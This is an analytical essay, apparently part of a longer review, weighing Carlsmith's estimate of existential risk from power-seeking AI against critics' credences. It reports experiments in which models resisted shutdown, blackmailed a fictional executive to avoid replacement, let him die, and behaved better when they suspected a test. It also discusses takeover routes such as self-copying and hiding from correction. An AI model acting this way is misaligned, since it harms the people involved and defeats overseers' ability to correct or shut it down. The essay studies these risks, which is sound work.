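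Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Nanda had also reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated the original experiment but told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the maths problems, and the models stopped resisting. A model that prevents shutdown because it thinks its user cares more about the maths has misunderstood its instructions, and Carlsmith's definition of misalignment excludes such mistakes.

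The shutdown experiments are therefore evidence of local power-seeking at most. A model with survival as a final goal would probably not have stopped resisting so readily when given a clearer instruction. But a system that overvalues finishing its task can resist people even if survival is not one of its goals, and this is the simplest form of the problem Carlsmith described. The experiments also suggest that developers can sometimes fix it with little effort, which is a reason to lower one's credence in Alignment Difficulty.

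### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known experiment of this sort. It tested sixteen models from several developers in fictional companies where the models could read and send email. In one scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industry. It then learned from the email that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

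Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals alone could lead to blackmail. When neither was present, the models almost always behaved well. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit personal information made blackmail rarer but did not stop it.

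Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail would be unethical, and then did it anyway. This is the clearest evidence against reading too much into the GPT-4o test. The models' behavior also contrasts with Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, because they had something to gain by wronging one person and most of the time they did it.

In a still more artificial scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the automatic call for help. Taken at face value, this is evidence that those models would do grave harm to individuals. But it falls far short of showing that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity, since a person who would let a rival die to keep a job might still be horrified by the idea of conquering the world.

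There are good reasons to be somewhat cautious about the blackmail result. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models few alternatives and had put all the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the expected next step in a story. They also said they knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues (2025) criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on anecdotes, used too few controls and attributed too many human traits to the animals.

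*Agentic Misalignment* provides some evidence on whether the models were just role-playing. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether its situation was real or a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. If it had been acting out a story for the researchers, we might expect the reverse. The comparison is imperfect because the model may not have believed what it wrote, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

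This difference matters for the half of Alignment Difficulty that Carlsmith found especially hard to judge, whether unsafe systems would still be attractive to deploy. He expected tests to expose many of them unless the systems were actively deceiving people. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass without planning to deceive anyone, and its developers might deploy it in good faith. If Thorstad's 0.1% is right, this is very unlikely to happen with systems far more capable than Claude Opus 4. Carlsmith's 40% easily allows for it, but also depends on such faults staying hard to remove once developers know to look for them, and a few experiments on 2025 models can't show whether they will.

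## From harmful incidents to the permanent loss of human control

A flawed AI system can pass its tests, go into use and still do little harm. Carlsmith's argument therefore also requires that such systems do enormous damage, that people permanently lose control to them, and that this loss be an existential catastrophe. If the earlier premises are true, Carlsmith's credences in High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment give a 26% chance that both are true, while Thorstad's give 0.15%.

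### A trillion dollars of damage

The threshold for High-Impact Failures is $1 trillion of damage in total. For comparison, Carlsmith lists the costs of some past disasters, including about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina and about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Because the damage adds up across systems, the premise could come true in very different ways. A million systems that each stole a million dollars would reach the trillion-dollar threshold, and so might one system that took over a large country's electricity supply and refused to give it back. The seizure would look much more like the start of a takeover than the thefts, which would be a crime wave. A single break-in that cost a company $100 million would be alarming, but it would take ten thousand of them to reach the threshold.

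Carlsmith thinks developers will have strong reasons to prevent failures on this scale. If nobody can build a house-cleaning robot that reliably avoids killing the cat, he expects that companies will have trouble selling the robots and that few cats will be killed. Accidents are also expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

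Carlsmith worries that a system could prove extremely useful before it did anything wrong. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines or planning election campaigns. The chimps do this well, but they don't care about helping people, and some would seize power if it got them more food. In a pandemic there would be great pressure to use them anyway, and a politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it. People could know what the chimps want and still give them more influence, until some of the chimps have an opportunity to take more.

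Competition doesn't always make companies reckless. Drug companies also race to be first, and Carlsmith suggests that regulation and legal liability may keep their products reasonably safe. He is more pessimistic about AI because many different organisations will eventually be able to build APS systems, and whoever takes the risk bears only part of the harm. He compares this with climate change. An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, found the comparison misleading, since far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build such systems. The reviewer gave High-Impact Failures 10%, lower than Thorstad's 30%.

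### Warning shots

Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice a system seeking power and stop it. This might be as easy as shutting down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, but it would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at judging what they can get away with. Carlsmith therefore expects a good number of "warning shots", in which fairly weak systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or get access to resources without permission. He would take these very seriously as evidence that current alignment methods were failing. He also expects them to come before any trillion-dollar failure, so High-Impact Failures would come true only if people responded inadequately.

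Carlsmith gives several reasons why harmful incidents might still lead to a permanent loss of human control. Knowing about a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. As systems get better at predicting what people will notice, the warnings may become rarer while the problem remains, and people might wrongly conclude that earlier systems failed only because they were stupid. Some developers may also understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

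But people have sometimes given up or limited technologies that seemed very useful. Carlsmith mentions human cloning and the decline of nuclear power in countries like the United States after several accidents, a decline he thinks may have done more harm than good. Aschenbrenner thinks society is far too cautious about new technology. In his review, he pointed out that no country deliberately infected volunteers to test Covid vaccines in 2020, although he thought doing so could have brought vaccines forward by at least six months and given that country a huge advantage. Carlsmith granted that such caution was worth remembering, but cited research that makes viruses more dangerous as a counterexample.

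The examples of caution are some evidence that a bad enough scare would make governments act, but weaker evidence that the action would work. Unlike a nuclear power station, an AI system might copy itself abroad before a government could shut it down.

### How much time there would be

How much a warning helps depends on how fast AI systems are improving. Suppose a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage would have to become four times as capable, on some scale, before it could take over. If capability doubles every six months, people have a year to respond. If AI systems are doing most of the research and capability doubles every month, people have two months. Carlsmith doesn't assume progress this rapid, but he thinks it is one of the main ways correction could fail.

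The two most pessimistic named reviewers thought people would respond badly. Daniel Kokotajlo gave Disempowerment 95%. According to the published summary of his review, much of the case for optimism depends on warning shots, and there are many ways to miss out on suitable ones. Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument that combines the last three premises into one. Soares gave the combined premise 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 20%.

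Soares thinks mostly in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage", which an AI system would have if it could defeat everyone else. He believes a system mainly needs very good thinking for this, because anyone with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work. He also expects sudden jumps in what systems can do. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If AI systems improve like that, they might go from harmless to unstoppable with hardly any stage in between at which they could do great damage but people could still stop them.

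Soares also thinks people would have a harder task than a hostile system. They would need to use AI to stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world, and then make sure the future went well. A system that cared nothing for people could choose from a much wider range of actions, including cruder and more destructive ones.

Carlsmith was not convinced that abilities arrive so suddenly. He replied to Soares that the first powered planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and that planes then improved over time. The comparison between engineers and six-year-olds impressed him more. He also said that stories of a decisive advantage become harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking ability. Persuading people or producing goods efficiently would be slower routes to power and would give others more opportunities to react. Soares replied that the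 more exotic abilities were easily enough for his argument.

Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening incident leading to a worldwide pause. Carlsmith replied that there might be only a narrow range of capability in which a system could frighten the world into a pause but not disempower people. If the range is that narrow, a system capable of a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to take over, which fits Soares's estimate of 95% better than Carlsmith's own 40%.

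### What people would have to lose

AI systems could disempower humanity without any single system ending up in charge. Carlsmith points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it. The systems might not need much violence either, since they could gain a lot of their power by selling people things they want.

Several bad outcomes would fall short of Disempowerment. People might contain the systems after a trillion dollars of damage. Or they might be unable to remove some systems without shutting down the internet, and decide to share power with them. Carlsmith doesn't count this as losing power entirely, though he thinks it would already be dire and might not last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power. People might also lose control of almost everything and regain it fifty years later.

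Thorstad cites a suggestion from forthcoming work by Adam Bales that we could distinguish between notions of disempowerment and doubt that the most problematic kind will occur. A sceptic who draws this distinction can admit that AI systems may well take over some institutions, or hold great power for a while, and still think permanent disempowerment very unlikely.

### Whether AI systems would keep one another in check

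Aschenbrenner gave the fullest argument for optimism about correction. He thinks the world is already full of badly behaved agents that restrain one another. His main example is China, which he describes as very misaligned and probably power-seeking, with 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He also cites Amazon as a powerful agent whose aims differ from everyone else's. He expects competition to restrain misaligned AI systems in the same way, because other people will have capable AI systems too, which they could use to defend computer networks or fight other AI systems. As a last resort, the US Navy could stop computer chip shipments, and missiles could destroy a rogue system's data centres.

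Carlsmith replied that competition might stop any one system from ruling the world and still not help humans. His example is a group of powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be evenly matched and hold one another in check for ever, but this would not protect humans who were too weak to compete with any of them.

People could do this by building aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Carlsmith agrees this would be great, but the argument has by now assumed that alignment is hard. Otherwise, people would have to rely on other advantages, such as weaker AI tools, good computer security and control over chips. He thinks these would mostly be a temporary fix if they worked at all, and says this is probably his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

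Aschenbrenner thought it would be easy to tell one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith answered that a misaligned defender might also seize power if it got the chance, and that anyone who wanted it to win would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that so many different systems would all fail in the same way and work together. Carlsmith didn't think they would need to work together. If nobody has found out how to build an aligned system, everyone who builds an AI system will build a misaligned one. Destroying data centres might not be enough, because training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. It might also have hidden itself or persuaded people to protect it.

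I think Aschenbrenner's examples are less reassuring than they look because China and Amazon consist of people. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that human organisations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values. A government loses most of its power if all its soldiers refuse to fight. AI systems would be similarly vulnerable while they depended on human workers, but the world could be much more automated by the time anyone builds APS systems.

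Still, Carlsmith lists many obstacles such systems would face. A system that outperforms the best individual people may not outperform the best organisations, especially if those organisations have AI systems of their own. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Scientific experiments take time, however clever the scientist is. A system that is very good at hacking by today's standards would have to get past the defences of its own time. These obstacles are a large part of why Carlsmith doesn't think a power-seeking system will necessarily gain power.

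The table gives several reviewers' credences in the last three premises, with the chance of both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment that follows from them.

| Reviewer | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Both | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 98% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 70% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 50% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
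| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 95% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 98% |

Some of the reviewers who argue along similar lines to Thorstad give very different probabilities. Ben Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems and the advantages humans might have besides intelligence, but he gave Disempowerment a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Tarsney was more hopeful than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures, but less hopeful about what would follow one. The anonymous engineer expected people to act on warnings before the damage reached a trillion dollars, and thought that if they didn't, they would almost certainly lose control.

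### What Thorstad's 0.5% requires

The published summary of Thorstad's review gives no reason for his 0.5% estimate. One other reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, was at least as confident that humanity would keep or regain control, putting the chance of permanent disempowerment far below 1%. The next lowest estimate is Aschenbrenner's 20%.

The size of the damage alone is not a strong reason to expect a takeover. Covid-19 did far more than a trillion dollars of damage, but no government permanently lost control of its country because of it. If AI systems are most likely to reach that threshold through many thefts and frauds, they might be nowhere near able to run the world. Unlike the virus, however, the AI systems will have been seeking power, with some success, by the time Disempowerment comes into question.

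Permanence is also a demanding condition. Suppose AI systems took control of everything, but people had a 1% chance each year of winning it back. The chance that people would still not have succeeded after 500 years would be less than 1%. With these invented numbers, Thorstad could think a takeover quite likely and still give permanent disempowerment a tiny probability.

But the chance of recovery probably wouldn't stay constant, because AI systems that wanted to keep power would try to reduce it. If it started at 1% a year and fell by a twentieth each year, people would have about an 82% chance of never regaining control. If the systems killed everyone, the chance of recovery would fall to zero at once. Human tyrants grow old and depend on followers who may turn against them. As Carlsmith notes, AI systems might be able to copy and back themselves up, and a biological weapon that killed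 people wouldn't affect the systems.

So Thorstad can't justify 0.5% just by pointing out that "permanently" is a strong word. He must also think that AI systems would almost never gain full control, or that people could usually take it back soon afterwards. His later argument that few agents want total control gives him some support, but the systems in question have already shown that they will do great harm to gain power.

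Nobody has ever had to take power back from machines that were better than people at research or strategy, so there is no good track record to consult. Aschenbrenner's arguments about competition and human caution are good reasons to go below Carlsmith's 40%, but Aschenbrenner himself went down only to 20%. Thorstad would need much stronger arguments to justify 0.5%.

### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

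Thorstad and Carlsmith almost agree about the probability of Catastrophe, which Thorstad puts at 98% and Carlsmith at 95%. Some people are more hopeful because they expect sufficiently intelligent systems to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this. If you program a system to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead.

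Aschenbrenner gave Catastrophe only 50%, partly because he thought AI systems might well end up with better values than ours. He also argued that people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and probably win, so the systems that did take over would mostly be ones whose flaws seemed minor, such as one that maximised economic output and neglected opera. Carlsmith replied that people would usually lose control because they couldn't stop the systems, however much they wanted to. He also expected that pursuing economic output to an extreme would break its connection to human welfare.

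Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans had wrongly refused to give the AI systems power. Carlsmith agrees that AI systems might one day have a just claim to political rights, but he wants people to have time to understand what is at stake before deciding to share power.

Thorstad lists other reasons to deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Our descendants might suffer, or whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. Some philosophers hold that we don't make the world better by improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. Carlsmith's 98% gives these considerations very little weight. Even if he had accepted Aschenbrenner's 50%, his overall estimate would only have fallen by about half.

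## Whether multiplying six credences gives a sound estimate

Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give all six together a chance of about 1.6%. Several critics think this effect helps explain why Carlsmith's estimate is only 5%. They suspect that splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities gives a low answer to almost any question. If so, Thorstad's much lower estimate has the same problem, because he used the same method.

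The reviewers who objected to multiplying the credences were Soares, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, all of whom put the risk well above 5%. None of Thorstad's four published objections concerns this method, and he got his own total by multiplying his six credences.

### What splitting an argument gains, and how it can mislead

Splitting an argument into steps makes it harder to overlook a step the conclusion needs. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2021 forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, said that good forecasters often work this way. People tend to overestimate how likely a quarrel between countries is to end in war, and asking them about each stage in between usually lowers the estimate. But the longest chain the commenter could remember using had four steps, while Carlsmith's has six.

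Carlsmith listed three ways his method could go wrong. The first is that when people estimate a later premise, they may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have turned out true. Suppose six premises each have a 50% chance of being true, but are always true or false together. The chance that all six are true is then 50%, because once the first is true the others are certain. Someone who forgot this and multiplied 50% six times would get 1.6%.

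The second danger is that the estimate may depend on the number of premises. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, every extra premise lowers the estimate. Carlsmith added an appendix with a three-premise version of the argument to reduce this effect, but he warned that very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so the product is only a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith doubted that catastrophes outside his six premises made up more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, leaving them out would at most halve his estimate. The omission matters far more for an estimate as low as Thorstad's. A one-in-100,000 chance that alignment proves easy but somebody deploys a dangerous system anyway and causes a catastrophe would be about 45 times his entire figure. The reviewers'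 form asked only about scenarios in which all six premises are true, so 0.00002% is not Thorstad's estimate of the total risk from AI.

### The reviewers' estimates

The table gives every reviewer's credences, with Carlsmith's for comparison. The product column shows the product of the six credences, and the last column shows the total each reviewer stated, which they did not have to calculate from the premises. Soares originally used the three-premise version, so his row shows the credences he later made up on the spot for the six-premise version. David Wallace did not answer the question about Catastrophe, and the anonymous computer scientist may have misunderstood it.

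| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
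| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
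| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

The method can give very different answers. Thorstad's total is the lowest exact figure, and the next lowest, Garfinkel's, is about 18,000 times as high. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply their own credences and get totals six to thirteen times Carlsmith's. So even the critics of the method disagree with Carlsmith mostly about the premises. He had doubted that many people would accept his six credences and object only to his multiplying them.

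Kokotajlo is the only reviewer whose overall estimate is far from the product of his credences. He put the overall risk at 65%, but his credences multiply to about 44%. If he kept his 77% for Timelines, giving each of the other five premises about 97% would bring the product to 65%. The summary of his review mentions worries about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have trusted his direct estimate more than the product.

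### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy is the alleged error of reaching a very low probability by splitting an event into many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. At 50% per step, six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it came mainly from the number of steps.

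Soares's example of the error is an analysis by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed the stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, all of which Trump then got through. Soares thinks that when something passes the first one or two stages on such a list, the same cause will often carry it through the rest. The later conditional probabilities should therefore be so high that adding more stages would hardly lower the overall probability. Soares suspected that he had made the same mistake, since his six credences gave 69% and his three credences gave 77%.

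Carlsmith agreed about common causes but thought the remedy was better premises. If Trump would win because he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he is one. Multiplying is not a fallacy when a prediction really does need many separate things to happen. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

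He thought the argument about AI had at least two or three separate parts, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He could think of a few causes that might connect the premises, such as very rapid progress in AI or people responding incompetently in general. But he saw no reason why alignment should be harder in worlds where AI arrives sooner. The best connection he could find there was evidential, in that if the first few premises came true, we would have more reason to trust the pessimists about the rest.

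Others in the 2021 discussion thought 5% was suspiciously low for a different reason. One commenter pointed out that it means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. The commenter argued that if the danger were real, a careful study of the evidence should not leave someone that confident that it isn't. Carlsmith replied that if Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, we should doubt his next one even if it turns out to be right. Another commenter added that most events as specific as an AI system permanently disempowering humanity never happen, so an estimate of 5% is less bold than one of 95%.

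Thorstad's total is so low because he gave two of the premises credences of 0.1% and 0.5%, so reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain it. A reviewer who put every premise at 50% would get a figure about 70,000 times higher. If Thorstad made this kind of error, it was by not changing his later credences enough after supposing the earlier premises true.

### Asking what has to go right

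In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so people are safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares thought it might be more natural to ask what survival requires. In his sample argument, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research community takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these gives only a 22.5% chance of survival, even though none of the three credences is pessimistic.

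Soares used those numbers to show that whichever outcome needs several things to happen will tend to look unlikely, not as his own estimates. Carlsmith had included a positive version of his argument, which gives the chance that people will be fine, but in that version people still survive if any one premise fails. If each of the six premises has an even chance of failing, the probability of survival is 63 in 64, so the positive version does not answer Soares's point. Carlsmith said he had meant it to help readers who think it more respectable to doubt any claim they are given.

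Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful but replied that it assumes people need all three things to survive. They might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a not very competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If people were sure to survive with all three and had a 30% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

Lifland made a similar proposal, borrowing from board games the idea of a "win condition", a position from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, he suggested asking how likely humanity is to reach a stable position in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers people. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, use safer AI systems to watch for dangerous ones, and do much more alignment research in the meantime.

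He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether one particular system, or group of systems, would take over. They might then forget how many organisations could build the next one. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that caused a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%, even though each developer alone would look fairly safe.

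Carlsmith thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad for his report, since people could also misuse safe AI systems, or an unrelated disaster could occur. He accepted that people would need to reach a position where nobody deploys unsafe systems, and that he could have stressed this more. Lifland granted that unrelated disasters were beyond the report's scope but still wanted to know which positions would be stable.

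Both proposals are useful checks on an estimate made by multiplying credences. Neither shows by itself that Carlsmith's estimate is too low, because survival might require many things to go right or only one. Thorstad is almost certain that Alignment Difficulty is false. If he is right, very little else would have to go right for humanity to survive, and Soares's framing would also give a low risk.

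### The superforecasters

The original reviewers were mostly people with an interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Some were also AI experts. Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that the 21 first answered alone, then worked on a shared platform where they could question each other and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their judgments at that stage. The final figures are medians from May 2023.

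| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.1% | 58% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% |
| Stated total | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' first four medians gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is close to Carlsmith's figure of about 14%. But the superforecasters thought people would very probably keep or regain control after that, and Carlsmith was less confident.

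The superforecasters give Thorstad some support on Disempowerment, where they are much closer to his view than most of the named reviewers are. But their 5% is still ten times his figure, and on Alignment Difficulty they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith. Their overall estimate is a fifth of Carlsmith's and about 45,000 times Thorstad's. One of the AI experts gave different forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, which supports Thorstad's complaint that Carlsmith's report left the term unclear.

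Good Judgment's survey added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It explained the worry and asked forecasters whether the product of their credences differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The group's stated total was 1%, while its six median credences multiply to about 0.2%.

The gap is what the fallacy would produce, but multiplying medians could also account for some or all of it. For example, one forecaster might give two premises 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and a third 20% each. Multiplying each forecaster's own numbers gives 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%, so a gap can appear without any forecaster making a mistake.

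The forecasters answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of out-of-control AGI causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. These figures imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. This is consistent with the 1%, which covers a shorter period and only scenarios that satisfy all six premises. Carlsmith was less sure that a different definition could explain why the forecasters gave AGI only 40% by 2070 but APS systems 80%.

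Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat after the survey. He recognised that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so by Bayesian reasoning their lower numbers had to make him less confident. The change was small because the written arguments he had read had not moved him much, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to put the risk lower than he did. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record, and he was especially reluctant to defer to them about Catastrophe, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

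He compared the result with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI after arguing about it. A participant in that tournament replied that their group had hardly argued at all and that most of the superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in depth. This is a reason to give the tournament's figures less weight, though Good Judgment's exercise was a separate one.

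### What Thorstad would have to believe after a surprise

Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment assumes that Alignment Difficulty is true, which he considered a one-in-a-thousand event. Anyone who learned that something so unlikely had happened should wonder what else they had got wrong. AI systems might care about power more than expected, or training might give them fewer scruples. Either would also make the systems more likely to try to take control and keep it.

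Suppose, for example, that someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Carlsmith's view of AI is right. She thinks Alignment Difficulty has a 40% chance of being true if his view is right and a 0.06% chance if it is wrong. Her overall credence in Alignment Difficulty is then 0.1%, the same as Thorstad's.

If Alignment Difficulty turns out true, her credence in Carlsmith's view should rise from 0.1% to about 40%, because his view made this far more likely than hers did. If AI systems then do a trillion dollars of damage, that credence should rise to about 59%, since Carlsmith considers such damage more than twice as likely as Thorstad does. Even if she still accepts Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment whenever Carlsmith is wrong, her overall credence in it should now be about 24%. With Thorstad's figures for the other premises, her estimate of the total risk is about 0.0015%, roughly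 seventy times his.

Thorstad may already have allowed for this, since the form asked for conditional credences. He might think that people would regain control for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as their hold on weapons and factories. In that case, learning that alignment is hard would barely change his credence in Disempowerment. But 0.5% gives very little weight to the possibility that both his low credences rest on the same mistake.

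A more modest correction would raise Disempowerment from 0.5% to 10%, making his total about 0.00044%, or one in 230,000. Even if he became certain of High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, the total would reach only about 0.015%, because his credences in the first three premises already make the scenario so unlikely. Changing the later credences can therefore raise his estimate by a factor of several hundred, but can't bring it near 5% while Alignment Difficulty stays at 0.1%.

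### How sure to be of one's own argument

The LessWrong reader who laughed at Thorstad's estimate told people to calibrate. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and the things they call 0.1% likely about one time in a thousand. Nobody could check a forecast of one in five million against a track record, since that would take many millions of similar forecasts. The criticism makes more sense for the 0.1% Thorstad gives Alignment Difficulty. If he is wrong once in every hundred times he feels this sure of something, that figure should be nearer 1% and his total ten times higher. But the reader gave no evidence about how often Thorstad is wrong, and a total can be tiny without being badly calibrated, as in the example of the lottery winner and the shark.

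A related objection is that Thorstad should allow for the chance that his whole way of looking at the problem is mistaken. If he gave 99% weight to his own estimate and only 1% to Carlsmith's, the result would be

0.99 × 0.000022% + 0.01 × 5.1% ≈ 0.05%

This combined estimate is about 2,300 times his own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% weight on Carlsmith's estimate. To keep the combined estimate below twice his own figure, he would have to give Carlsmith's a weight of no more than about 1 in 233,000.

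Thorstad could reply that his credences already include his doubts about his own reasoning. But then the estimate he would reach if he trusted his own arguments must be even lower, and the weight he gives to views like Carlsmith's must already be tiny. He could also average the logarithms of the probabilities, as some forecasters do, to stop one high estimate from dominating. With the same weights, this gives about 0.000025%. But ordinary averaging is the right method if the 1% is the chance that Carlsmith's figure is the one the evidence supports.

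Ordinary averaging depends too heavily on whose estimate we choose. Giving the 1% weight to Soares instead of Carlsmith would produce 0.77%, fifteen times as much. Carlsmith himself sketched an argument of this kind in his reply to Soares, in which readers ask how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right to be so pessimistic. Someone could always get a higher figure by naming a still more pessimistic person.

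Thorstad has answered arguments like this in a related debate, about whether improving the very long-term future is enormously important. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he responds to the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad objects that naming a claim isn't enough to justify giving it a 1% probability. He invents a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>. If people could demand 1% for any claim with high enough stakes, they could keep naming such claims for ever.

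Thorstad adds that most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them contradict one another. Defending an argument by giving its doubtful claims small probabilities also becomes less effective with each such claim. If a conclusion needs three doubtful claims and each has a probability of 1%, the conclusion has a probability of one in a million. Here Thorstad relies on the same kind of multiplication that Soares distrusts.

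Yetter-Chappell replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration. He also thought the Christmas carols were far less credible than the claim he was discussing, that humanity faces high existential risk now but will be much safer later if it survives. If someone disagreed, he wrote, settling the disagreement would be important. A commenter suggested that the real dispute was whether the claim deserved a very low credence.

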